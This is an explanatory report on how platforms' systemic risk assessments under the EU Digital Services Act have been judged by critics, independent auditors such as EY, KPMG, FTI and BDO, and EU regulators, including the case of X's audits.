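No company scored above "limited" on anything, and each received its lowest mark, or joint lowest, for evidence on safeguards.

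In the first round, the reviewers had found only general descriptions of how recommender systems were designed. In the second, TikTok acknowledged that its system can spread material very quickly, but it disclosed no negative findings and no empirical study. LinkedIn considered whether its design could make harm worse, then largely concluded that its professional character protects it. X now covered a fairly broad set of risks to public debate, including that people may keep quiet for fear of the consequences or see only views they already hold. Most of the others still wrote mainly about disinformation and elections.

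Results on the remaining benchmarks changed little. Companies again listed many safeguards without giving baseline figures, measured outcomes or reasons for choosing one safeguard over another. They described their teams without stating how many people worked on EU risks, and no report contained traceable evidence that outside advice had changed a safeguard.

*From First to Second Iteration* could have missed a small improvement, because it grades only the later reports and summarises the earlier ones in words. It also doesn't define the boundary between "weak" and "limited", and reviewers make much the same complaint about the platforms' own scores. But ECNL reached a similar conclusion on fundamental rights. Most first-round reports had no separate section on the subject, but by the third round all the services it studied except YouTube had one. Companies also admitted more often that automated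 moderation can harm users' rights. ECNL found the reports easier to read but still saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

### How well the replies hold up

The companies wrote their first reports without an official template, and their critics accept that this explains some of the inconsistency. Reich and Calabrese suggest that a rigid format might have hidden issues that the varied reports brought out. In *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, Jóźwiak describes a March 2025 workshop at which many researchers preferred to keep the definition of systemic risk fairly open, and some worried that an early, narrow definition would be hard to undo.

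The lack of a method remained a problem in later rounds. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, September 2026) still found it unclear how companies should identify, assess and document risks to fundamental rights, and proposed a decision tree to guide them. This lack of clarity helps explain why companies' scores are hard to compare, but it is a weaker excuse for the missing results. TikTok, for example, could report how many teenagers keep its screen-time limit switched on without a template.

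Companies also argue that detailed data could expose trade secrets or help people evade their safeguards. That is a good reason to withhold the exact signals a detection system uses, but a much weaker one for withholding totals and error rates. The Coordination Group proposes compromises for cases in between. For example, a platform could tell the public whether comments rank in the top quarter of the signals that determine a post's reach, and give the exact weight only to auditors. The later rounds support this distinction, since neither the appeal rates X published in 2025 nor the count of AI-labelled videos TikTok published in 2026 obviously helps an abuser.

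The companies have a stronger legal point when they say the DSA does not explicitly require them to publish all this evidence. The Coordination Group replies that the law is meant to build trust, which requires proof. This is a good argument for disclosure but does not establish a legal duty. The Commission can demand the supporting documents, though Reich and Calabrese object that the reports lose much of their purpose if the Commission has to ask for the basic facts separately.

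A more hopeful reply is that practice improves with repetition. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) describes a "virtuous loop" in which companies assess their risks with the help of civil society, the Commission reviews the result, and the companies must take the criticism into account the following year. Over time, civil society would help define what counts as acceptable risk, a judgement Eder would not entrust to profit-seeking companies or public authorities. The loop depends on the Commission insisting that companies involve civil society groups. Otherwise, Eder warns, the law could make matters worse, because company lawyers may advise against consulting anyone in case a regulator later asks why the company ignored the advice it received.

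Broughton Micova also favours learning through repeated rounds and gives early examples of outside scrutiny leading to change. After its first audit, LinkedIn promised to improve its complaints process and the information it gives users when it removes their posts. Meta added missing accuracy measures to its transparency reports. But these changes concerned specific duties elsewhere in the DSA, where the auditor had a clear expectation to enforce.

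The first three rounds give little support to the idea that repetition alone is enough. Companies can also drop a safeguard between rounds. X's 2023 report listed the ability to block other users as protection against gender-based violence, and in 2024 X changed the feature so that blocked accounts could still read a user's public posts. Eder's full loop remains untested, since ECNL was still asking the Commission for clear standards in March 2026.

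It is also unclear how much official guidance helps. The Commission published guidelines on elections in 2024, but Reich and Calabrese complained that the way Meta organised its report made it hard to check whether the company had followed them. Ratings for public debate were still low in late 2025, but they cover more than elections, so a company could follow the guidelines closely and still score badly.

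The remaining worry is that stricter duties would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Eder compares online harm with carbon emissions. A government can measure a factory's emissions and set a limit, but there is no comparable measure of harm to public debate. A government that set detailed moderation standards could also influence the debate that decides whether it stays in power.

ECNL found that neither YouTube's nor TikTok's risk assessment seriously examined the moderation decisions the company had reversed, or what those reversals meant for free expression. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation and reversed 247,357 decisions, just over half. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints. These figures do not give the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think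 the platform is wrong, so TikTok's claim that its automated moderation is over 98% accurate could still be true.

A duty that measured only how much illegal material a platform missed would encourage it to remove more legal material too. For terrorist content, Broughton Micova therefore proposes balancing targets for preventing exposure with targets for protecting fundamental rights. Design changes can avoid some of this conflict. Switching off autoplay for children, for example, leaves every video available. Demoting a post is gentler than deleting it but still restricts the author's reach, and the DSA gives users a right to challenge demotions that enforce a platform's rules.

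## What did the auditors test, and what did they conclude?

Auditors could question staff, read code and demand internal records, so they were much better placed to judge the quality of a risk assessment than outside readers, who had to rely on what the companies published.

In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, three large accounting firms did almost all the work.

| Audit firm | Services it audited in the first round |
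| --- | --- |
| EY | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok |
| FTI Consulting | X |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia |

EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of the 19 services. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) counts only nine audits for EY but names ten EY clients. Zornetta worries that many of these firms already did business with the platforms, and that experience of auditing accounts may not equip a firm to judge content moderation. Companies had few alternatives, because the DSA requires auditors to understand risk management, the technology and the societal risks. Companies can still change auditors between rounds, as X did when it replaced FTI with BDO for the second round, according to DSA Observatory's *What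 are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

### Most duties passed, but most services failed

Two KPMG benchmark studies compare the published audits. *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) covers the first round, and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second. KPMG has a stake in the subject, since it audits platforms under the DSA and advertises its expertise in DSA compliance. But its counts come from public reports, so others can check them.

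| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All duties, 2024 | 72% | 17% | 11% | Not counted |
| All duties, 2025 | 79% | 15% | 6% | Not counted |
| Article 34(1), assess systemic risks, 2025 | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Article 34(2), examine how the service's features influence them, 2025 | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Article 34(3), keep the supporting documents, 2025 | 87% | 9% | 0% or 4% | 4% or 0% |
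| Article 35(1), reduce the risks, 2025 | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The last 4% for Article 34(3) is a single audit, which was either negative or inconclusive.

Auditors were positive about 79% of duties in 2025 but gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, got a fully positive one. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. The first round was similar. KPMG's figures imply that 16 of the 19 services received a negative opinion and two received none. *From regulation to reality*, an earlier article by KPMG staff in Compact, put the number of negative reports at 18, which is consistent with KPMG's figures if it included those two.

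The overall results are so much worse because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. YouTube had 65 applicable duties in the first round. If each duty had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, a service with that many duties would have about a 2% chance (0.94⁶⁵) of avoiding one.

YouTube's own result shows how little the overall opinion can reveal about systemic risk. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) contains what EY called a "Qualified (Negative) Opinion". Accountants give a qualified opinion when a company complied except in certain respects, but the DSA's rules have no such category, so EY had to call it negative. Zornetta records 62 duties that YouTube met and three that it met only in part, all of them about reporting:

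- Google had combined figures on account suspensions for several of its services.
- YouTube had missed its own four-day target for 14% of the statements it must send to a Commission database to explain its moderation decisions.
- It had not published the accuracy of its moderation for each language.

EY reached no negative conclusion on how YouTube assessed or reduced systemic risks, though a reader who saw only the overall opinion could easily assume it did.

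The rise from 72% to 79% is also hard to interpret. Four services had their first audit in 2025, so the two rounds cover different groups. X had nine negative conclusions from FTI in 2024 and none from BDO in 2025, and it is unclear from the audits alone how much of that change came from X and how much from the new auditor. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of any service in 2025. Its 2025 auditor judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each judgement to every duty in that article, so one failure could count several times.

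Some of the improvement looks real, because it concerns specific defects that companies could fix. The share of negative conclusions fell from 26% to 5% on the duty to give users reasons for moderation decisions, and from about 26% to 5% on manipulative design.

### Why records score better than risks

An auditor checks compliance with Article 34(3) by asking for the documents behind the risk assessment and seeing whether the company kept them. For Article 34(1), the auditor has to decide whether the company looked diligently for risks to elections, children's health or free expression and weighed them properly, with no agreed list of risks to compare with the company's.

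The figures for single duties include audits that reached no conclusion, but the 79% excludes them. A fairer comparison excludes them from both, and the gap is still large. Of the auditors who reached a conclusion in 2025, 39% were fully positive about the risk assessment and 37% about the measures to reduce the risks.

However, few of the rest were negative. KPMG found the highest share of negative conclusions, 43%, on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about the content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. An auditor can check a sample of reports to see whether the platform sent these messages. Only 5% of conclusions on Article 34(1) were negative, but 45% came with comments. KPMG takes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 as a sign of how broad and subjective these duties are. An auditor who cannot point to a standard that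 the company breached can still recommend improvements.

Most of the recommendations concerned procedure, and a company could act on most of them without learning whether its service harms anyone. In 2024 auditors commented on missing training, controls and written procedures for assessing risk. A year later most companies had a general framework, and auditors wanted better records, especially of how companies assessed new features. That request is partly about substance, since a company that overlooks a new feature may never examine its dangers. Auditors also criticised weak links between mitigation measures and measurable controls, and poor records of the reasons and timetables for those measures.

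### What "testing" meant

In the first round, 17 of the 19 audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than financial accounts. It allows auditors to inspect documents and code, watch a procedure, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties, or repeat a procedure themselves.

KPMG found that 79.5% of the first-round procedures tested compliance directly, either alone or together with tests of the company's internal controls. Auditors used these direct, or "substantive", tests partly because the controls were too new or too weak to rely on, and a substantive test can consist of reading the company's own records, so the high share does not necessarily mean that the audits were demanding.

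EY's audit of YouTube's risk assessment is one example. The audit covered August 2023 to May 2024, and EY gathered evidence for it between February and September 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes several of the procedures from EY's report.

EY inspected the "scoring criteria, thresholds, and rationale for the probability and severity" of each risk. Google had largely kept this material out of its public assessment. But it is unclear from the description whether EY questioned the criteria or would have scored any of the risks differently.

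EY also read the recommender system's code and internal documentation, which outsiders could not have done, and found that the main parameters matched those on Google's public website. This established that Google had described the system accurately, but it did not rule out harms such as keeping teenagers watching late into the night.

Finally, EY had to check whether YouTube had considered how people might deliberately manipulate the service. EY concluded that YouTube had done so appropriately, and the main evidence it cited was the reasoning in YouTube's own risk assessment.

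Holznagel concludes that auditors mostly reviewed how companies had assessed their risks, and seldom checked whether those assessments were right. Holznagel bases this conclusion on the public versions of most first-round reports. Direct tests are compulsory when auditors have "reasonable doubts", and Holznagel argues that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already given them such doubts about recommender systems.

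Tests of simpler duties could also be limited. Platforms must confirm receipt when someone reports illegal content. EY inspected a submission on Facebook and saw that the confirmation went out automatically. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it fails. Holznagel proposes instead sending many reports and measuring the response, as happened under an earlier German law on social networks.

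EY also raised no objection to how Facebook and Instagram offered a feed not based on profiling, as Article 38 requires. Campaigners had complained that the setting did not last, so users had to keep choosing it. An auditor could have found this by selecting the option, leaving the app and coming back.

### The same duty, tested differently

Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial, and to show this clearly to others. It matters most for influencers paid to promote products. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared how auditors checked this duty on eight social media services. All eight passed, but the only procedure every audit used was asking the company's managers or other responsible staff how the system worked.

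Seven of the services had a tool for labelling such posts, and their auditors all tried to find it. Only five checked whether other users could see the label, and two checked whether it appeared in the languages of EU member countries. Deloitte was the only auditor to state a sample size, which for LinkedIn was one video. The eighth service, X, instead expected users to add a hashtag such as #ad. FTI passed X but recommended a proper label, and X declined to add one because FTI's conclusion had been positive.

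EY varied its approach even among its own clients. It found that people uploading videos through YouTube's mobile app could not declare them as commercial the way they could on a computer, and YouTube agreed to change this. But on Pinterest, EY did not mention the "paid partnership" label that the platform offers influencers.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all, assessed three groups of duties that depend on algorithms. Two researchers read each report independently. For each of the 12 combinations of service and duty, the team recorded how the auditor checked compliance, what evidence it cited, which limits it admitted and what it concluded. The table summarises the main differences they found.

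| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not establish that the options had worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that YouTube classified minors and adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate | Used the age that users had stated | Reached no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors |
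| Prevent advertisers from targeting people by sensitive data such as health or religion | Found that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied partly on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

Meta had stopped showing advertisements to users it identified as minors, but the audit relied on stated age, so it did not cover a 12-year-old who had entered an adult's date of birth. Similarly, an advertiser blocked from using forbidden keywords can still reach much the same people by targeting their behaviour.

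According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG had admitted the limits of its checks, while YouTube received positive conclusions on claims that had no supporting figures. If auditors generally work this way, a company does better with an auditor who is less candid about its evidence. Four reports are too few to establish that they do, especially since EY wrote three of them, and the difference could come from the two firms' habits or from the platforms.

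Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not see the confidential annexes, so the auditors may have done more than the public reports describe. They propose that auditors use automated accounts that imitate users and record how the algorithm responds. To check the duty on minors, an auditor could compare the advertisements shown to accounts of different ages, without relying on the platform's description of its system.

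### What the audits uncovered

Zornetta gives the auditors more credit, at least for finding errors in published figures. This study covers all 19 first-round audits, tabulates their conclusions, and examines the duties to report on content moderation in detail.

The auditors found problems at most of the services. At Zalando, Deloitte applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its transparency report. Booking.com had published inaccurate figures on government orders to act against illegal products. Facebook and Instagram had left out restrictions on users' ability to earn money from their posts. LinkedIn had no complete list of the systems and steps behind its figures, so Deloitte could not verify them. Booking.com had the worst results. Of its 80 applicable duties, it met 33 and received negative conclusions on 17, and the auditors reached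 no conclusion on the other 30.

Deloitte could catch Zalando's error because a second person with the same data should be able to reach the correct count of moderation decisions. There is no correct severity score for harm to public debate, but an auditor could still score the risk separately and explain any difference from the company's score. The published descriptions of EY's work on YouTube do not mention such an exercise.

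Auditors missed discrepancies that outsiders could find, even in things that could be counted. X had reported 19,828 automated moderation actions, but none of its statements in the Commission's database mentioned automation. FTI still found that X had met its duty to send statements to the database. Zornetta notes that few auditors systematically compared the companies' transparency reports with the database, although this would have been an obvious check.

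The audits also made public some of the companies' own definitions of vague legal terms. Holznagel reports that Facebook interpreted "timely" handling of users' complaints as within 72 hours. It treated users as "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven infringements in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours in the region concerned, which Holznagel finds surprisingly lenient. Facebook had set no time limit for handling notices from trusted flaggers, the expert organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. Regulators and campaigners can now argue that 72 hours is too long or seven infringements too many, even though EY did not.

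Auditors have occasionally objected to the design of a service. In the second round, an auditor gave one service a negative conclusion under Article 25, which bans designs that deceive or manipulate users. The auditor objected to time-limited promotional offers and to infinite scroll, which loads new content as the user moves down the page. Infinite scroll could also be a systemic risk under Article 34, but under Article 25 the auditor had a specific prohibition to apply.

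The third round, in late 2026, had a wider scope. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the EU's code of conduct on disinformation became part of the audits for the platforms that had signed it. Auditors could also use the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting minors to challenge a company's own benchmarks. The round is not yet complete, so there are no totals to compare with KPMG's earlier figures.

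Scott and Jahangir report that, in a published audit of Pornhub, FTI judged the company's reasons for not verifying every visitor's age inadequate and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had not changed its policy after the first negative conclusion, and FTI has no power to make it do so.

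## What did audit firms say they could not judge?

The large audit firms declined to interpret the law, to give assurance on algorithms, or to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating, so their audits left these questions unanswered. These exclusions affect much of Articles 34 and 35, even though each looks like ordinary professional caution. The articles consist largely of vague legal terms applied to algorithms, and the Commission has investigated several of the biggest platforms under them.

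### What the law means

EY's service agreement with Meta states that EY will not provide "opinions of legal interpretation". EY's audit report on Facebook says Meta is responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms". Holznagel, who quotes both passages, found no place in that report where EY interpreted the DSA or explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the second-round audit of X, likewise leaves interpretations and benchmarks to X.

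On these terms, an auditor can find that Facebook handles complaints within its own 72-hour limit, but not that 72 hours is too slow. The company itself decides whether the limit is short enough, and it has an interest in the answer.

Where a company has no definition, EY's Facebook report uses the text of the law as the audit criterion. BDO did the same for X. Article 41(7), for example, requires a company's board to devote "sufficient time" to managing risk and to ensure "adequate resources". BDO copied this as its criterion, recorded that the board had "devoted time" and that "resources were allocated", and reached a positive conclusion. Its findings omit the words "sufficient" and "adequate". BDO may have considered them, but a reader can't tell how little time would have led it to fail X.

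The firms have a serious reason to be reluctant, because ISAE 3000, the standard behind most of these audits, requires suitable criteria. These should be neutral and clear enough for different auditors to reach reasonably consistent results. The DSA's requirement for "effective" measures against harm to civic discourse is far less clear than that. An auditor who decides what counts as effective is making a rule that the Commission or a court may later reject.

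Industry raised the problem before the first audits. CCIA Europe (2023), a trade association of technology companies, suggested limiting audits in the first years to "binary obligations", which a company either meets or doesn't. Auditors would take on the vaguer duties as regulators and courts clarified them. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, proposed that the first audits give only limited assurance, in which the auditor does less work and reports whether anything suggested a breach. But as Deloitte noted, the final rules still required reasonable assurance, so the firms had to be highly confident that companies had met standards nobody had defined.

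Holznagel replies that the criterion is the DSA itself. In this view, an auditor can use a company's benchmarks as a unit of measurement, but one who also adopts the company's reading of the law is only checking the company against its own interpretation. Auditors who interpret the law themselves might disagree with each other, as lower courts do, but Holznagel considers this useful because several parties are meant to work out what diligence means under the DSA.

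This argument is right about the purpose of an audit, but the detailed rules make the company's benchmarks the starting point, which gives the firms more of an excuse than Holznagel allows. EY could still have commented that Facebook's benchmark of seven infringements a year was lenient, but by Holznagel's account it never challenged a definition even this mildly.

FTI went a little further in its audit of X. It ran readability tests on X's terms of service and judged that a 12- or 13-year-old with average reading skills could understand them, so readers at least know what standard it applied. But for most duties, FTI's section on audit criteria lists only its sources, such as documents and interviews.

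### How the algorithms work

EY's report on YouTube, as Holznagel quotes it, gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases.

EY wrote that it had examined the algorithms as far as it needed to judge YouTube's compliance with particular duties, so it may only have meant that its audit did not certify the whole recommender system. That limit is reasonable for a narrow duty, such as publishing an accurate description of the recommender.

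The exclusion is much harder to reconcile with Article 34(2), which requires the company to examine how the design of its recommender system influences each risk. It also makes the safeguards required by Article 35 harder to audit. If a platform's main safeguard against some harmful kind of video is to recommend it less often, an auditor who gives no assurance on how the recommender operates has little basis for calling that safeguard effective.

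Holznagel calls the statement a "white flag" and argues, correctly, that if algorithms may misbehave, auditors should test them. The firms also cannot use a lack of expertise as an excuse, because the European Commission's audit rules let a company hire several auditors and let auditors subcontract specialists in algorithmic systems.

A better defence is that nobody has decided how much a recommender system may amplify harmful material before its owner breaks the law. But an auditor can measure amplification without a threshold. It could report how often the system recommended videos about extreme dieting to test accounts set up as 13-year-olds, and leave the Commission to decide whether that was too often.

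### Duties under investigation

The third exclusion comes from the European Contact Group, a joint body of large accounting firms that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. DSA Observatory reports that the group's position paper advised auditors that, in many cases, they should not reach a conclusion on a duty if the Commission is already investigating the company's compliance with it. The advice had some influence, and KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2025) found that the first reports also generally followed the group's guidelines on structure.

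For this reason, auditors in the first round issued disclaimers of opinion on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Holznagel lists 14 provisions on which EY reached no conclusion for Facebook, and six on which KPMG reached none for TikTok. Both lists include the protection of minors and researchers' access to data. The audits therefore provide the least evidence on the duties where the Commission has the strongest reasons to doubt compliance.

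EY's stated reason was that the investigations might "present potentially significant contrary evidence". Auditors have trouble finding out what the Commission knows. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study of the X investigation, found the enforcement process largely opaque because the Commission publishes few documents on its methods, sources and results. BDO wrote that it could not get enough documentation of the reasons and criteria behind the proceedings against X.

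DSA Observatory sees liability as a second, unstated reason. If an auditor passes a company and the Commission then finds a breach, the auditor may face legal or professional trouble.

Holznagel considers several possible legal defences for the gaps and rejects them all:

- Article 37 contains no explicit exception for duties under investigation.
- Confidentiality allows a company to black out parts of the published report, but does not allow the auditor to skip the work.
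- An auditor can't blame an uncooperative client when, as EY wrote of Meta, the client "cooperated fully".
- Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves, and the auditors did not invoke it anyway.

The first point is correct but doesn't settle the matter, because the rules let an auditor withhold any conclusion it can't reach with reasonable assurance, as long as it explains why. The firms mostly didn't use the defences that the other three points address, and instead argued that evidence was missing.

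That argument would apply to any audit, because someone outside the company may always hold contrary evidence, whether or not there is an investigation. Reasonable assurance does not require certainty. Much of the evidence on how a company assessed its risks is also inside the company, where the auditor has a legal right to see it. An open investigation suggests that a breach is more likely, but auditors normally respond to a higher risk of error by doing more work. The firms treat the opening of proceedings as a reason to stop, whereas Holznagel would count it as grounds for the "reasonable doubts" that make direct tests compulsory.

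The liability argument is stronger. A positive conclusion can embarrass an auditor if the Commission later finds a breach, and a negative one can anger a client if the Commission later clears it. BDO tried to limit its liability by accepting responsibility only to X, as far as the law permits, but X could still bring a claim. But fear of a wrong verdict only justifies withholding the verdict. An auditor could still run its tests, publish the results and leave the legal judgement to the Commission. BDO instead wrote that it was "unable to test and opine" on the duties under investigation.

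### X's first auditor

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. FTI, which audited X from March to August 2024, reached conclusions on the duties under investigation, against the European Contact Group's advice. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk.

The table compares its results with those of BDO a year later and with the position at the Commission in December 2025.

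| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | Positive with comments | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Examine how the service's features influence them, Article 34(2) | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | No conclusion | Passed | Not investigated |
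| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Avoid deceptive design, Article 25(1) | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Keep a public archive of advertisements, Article 39 | Passed, mostly with comments | No conclusion | Breach |
| Give researchers access to public data, Article 40(12) | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) reports FTI's finding on Article 34(2) that X had not made clear how its recommender systems, content moderation or advertising influenced each risk. X told FTI that it had assessed its data practices separately, but FTI never saw that assessment.

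One of FTI's examples was the sale of illegal goods. X listed five risks and five safeguards, then halved its risk score without linking any safeguard to a particular risk or indicating how much each would help. FTI also criticised X for treating "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", its policy of leaving some posts up but showing them to fewer people, only as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to assess the policy as a possible source of risk too, because it keeps those posts available.

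On Article 35, X told FTI that it judged its safeguards by how much prohibited content users reported after X's own systems had missed it. FTI identified no other measure of effectiveness and concluded that X could not confirm that its safeguards were reducing risk as expected. Outside readers had complained that X published no evidence of effectiveness, but they could not tell whether X was withholding it. FTI could ask X's staff, and its finding suggests that much of the evidence did not exist.

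FTI's audit also had weaknesses. FTI wrote that X had broken Article 34(1) by finishing its first assessment late, yet rated X's compliance with that duty "positive with comments". It cut back its planned tests of X's recommender systems because X's specialists were not available to help. X also argued that its system for selecting advertisements might be exempt from the duty to offer an option without profiling. FTI found this position not unreasonable and reached no conclusion on that system, so it too left a question of law to its client.

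### X's reply and its second auditor

X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) rejected FTI's recommendations on Articles 34(2) and 35(1), and two on the advertising archive, using the same paragraph each time. X wrote that the Commission was investigating these duties, that their meaning was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. X said it would wait for that decision, and wrote "Not applicable" under alternative measures.

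X accepted some of FTI's points, repairing a faulty contact page and promising to publish its moderation accuracy for each EU language. It rejected FTI's advice on age checks, arguing that the technical standard FTI suggested could involve collecting extra personal data, which Article 28(3) does not oblige platforms to do.

X's reason for waiting on systemic risk is much weaker. FTI had asked X to define what each safeguard was for, choose a measure of success and collect the data. This work would very likely be useful whatever the Commission decides.

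X then replaced FTI with BDO. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits by December 2025, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. DSA Observatory suggests that X chose a firm it could expect to stay silent on the duties under investigation. The sequence of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The DSA lets companies change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require them to do so periodically to protect independence.

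BDO examined 75 duties. It reached no conclusion on the ten under investigation. For another 14, including cooperation with out-of-court dispute bodies, BDO checked only the design of X's procedures, because nothing had happened during the year that would show whether they worked. It gave the remaining 51 a positive conclusion, with or without comments. It judged only one part of Articles 34 and 35, the duty to keep documents. FTI had asked for those documents several times without getting them.

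BDO called its overall opinion on X "negative", although it had reached no negative conclusions. It said the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps. EY faced the same kind of gaps at Facebook and gave no overall opinion. Both firms had withheld judgement, but a reader who compares only the overall results would think that BDO had found a breach at X and that EY had found nothing at Facebook.

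BDO may also have had less reason to say it could not judge some subjects than others. Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA* reports that the Commission sent X preliminary findings on deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data in July 2024. By the time BDO wrote its report, X had had the Commission's provisional view on those three subjects for more than a year, but had received no such findings on systemic risk.

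### Where FTI was too lenient

Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use the platforms' public data to study systemic risks. FTI gave X a positive conclusion on this duty six weeks after the Commission announced its preliminary view that X was in breach.

FTI's reasoning was poor. It wrote that X had provided "no documented evidence", but accepted this because neither the Commission nor the national regulator had yet made a request. Researchers can seek access under Article 40(12) without a regulator's request. That step belongs to a separate procedure for giving vetted researchers deeper access, and FTI had used the same wording in its section on that procedure. FTI did look at some access applications and saw no sign that X had refused researchers unreasonably. It also noticed that X was vetting applicants' legitimacy, which is not part of the Article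 40(12) duty, but did not pursue the point.

FTI also passed the advertising archive after its own test had failed. Article 39 requires the archive to be available through a programming interface, which lets researchers search it automatically. When FTI tried the interface, it got an error message that its account had no access. It recorded that it could not reach reasonable assurance on this element, but found X compliant overall.

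In December 2025 the Commission decided that X had breached both provisions and the ban on deceptive design, according to EU Reporter. EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that the decision brought the first fine under the DSA. FTI had already failed X on deceptive design, but for a different reason from the Commission's. FTI criticised X for lacking a proper process for spotting manipulative features, while the Commission objected to X's blue checkmarks.

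X had warned that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's. They did, but the reason was that FTI had been too lenient. The other firms' fear of contradiction is therefore reasonable. Still, FTI's report was useful to the Commission and the public because it included a failed test, which showed that its positive conclusion on the archive was doubtful. BDO avoided this kind of mistake by withholding its conclusion, but it also left readers with no test results.

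### What has changed since

In December 2025, DSA Observatory wrote that the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold conclusions during an investigation. It warned that if auditors do so until a company has exhausted its appeals, a disputed duty could go without an audit conclusion for years.

Auditors now have better criteria for a few duties. They have the 2025 guidelines on minors and the decision against X, which officially interprets the rules on researchers' access and advertising archives. Neither explains what counts as a diligent assessment of risks to elections or public debate.

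## How have regulators judged the assessments?

The auditors left the hardest questions about systemic risk to the regulators. Each year the regulators publish a joint survey of the platforms' risks, but they don't judge individual companies in it. The Commission does that through its investigations, which by July 2026 had led to two fines for poor risk assessment, both against online marketplaces.

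### The yearly survey

Article 35 of the DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, to publish a yearly report with the Commission. The report must identify and assess the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks in the EU and set out best practices for reducing them. The Board published the first on 18 November 2025. It drew on the platforms' risk assessments, transparency reports and replies to auditors, and on work by academics and campaigners.

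Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms* reports that the Commission considered the platforms' management of these risks generally effective. That reading is generous because, as Watolla points out, the Board wrote that it was not assessing compliance and declined to call any of the measures it listed a good or best practice.

Watolla, a researcher at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, criticises the Board for compiling material without examining it. The Board's report attributes some risks to "several" providers and civil society groups without naming them, so readers cannot tell which services the risks apply to. The Board covers the four groups of risk in the order of Article 34 but does not identify which are most common, or how they differ between countries. It also lists mitigation measures without assessing whether they are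 reasonable, proportionate or effective.

The Board had material for such an analysis. Watolla notes that in 2024 Facebook rated its inherent risk at tier 5 for child sexual abuse material, tier 4 for hate speech and tier 2 for intellectual property breaches. After accounting for safeguards, it rated all three at tier 2. By Meta's account, then, its safeguards lowered the risk by three tiers for child sexual abuse material but did not change the tier for intellectual property breaches. A regulator could have asked Meta for the evidence behind both results.

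Watolla's complaint that the Board left out foreseeable risks is less convincing. Watolla cites the Board's statement that it gives no overview of risks that "would have materialised". This is more naturally read as saying that the Board was describing possible risks, not claiming that the harm had already happened.

Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, found that regulators also still relied heavily on companies to flag potential problems more than two years after the duties began. The regulators expected researchers' access to platform data to improve later editions of the report.

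The European Board for Digital Services (2026) issued its second report on 1 July. The report sorts mitigation measures by type of service, so a reader can compare marketplaces with each other. The Board also observes that a business model built on maximising engagement may lead to design choices that make risks worse. But it again names no best practices, leaves these to future editions, and warns companies not to treat the report as guidance. It based its account of the risks on the published versions of the risk assessments, although the Commission and the national regulators receive the full text.

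The Board has some reason to be careful, since a public verdict could prejudice an open investigation. That risk is a better explanation for why it does not name failures than for why it does not name successes, which the law explicitly asks it to name.

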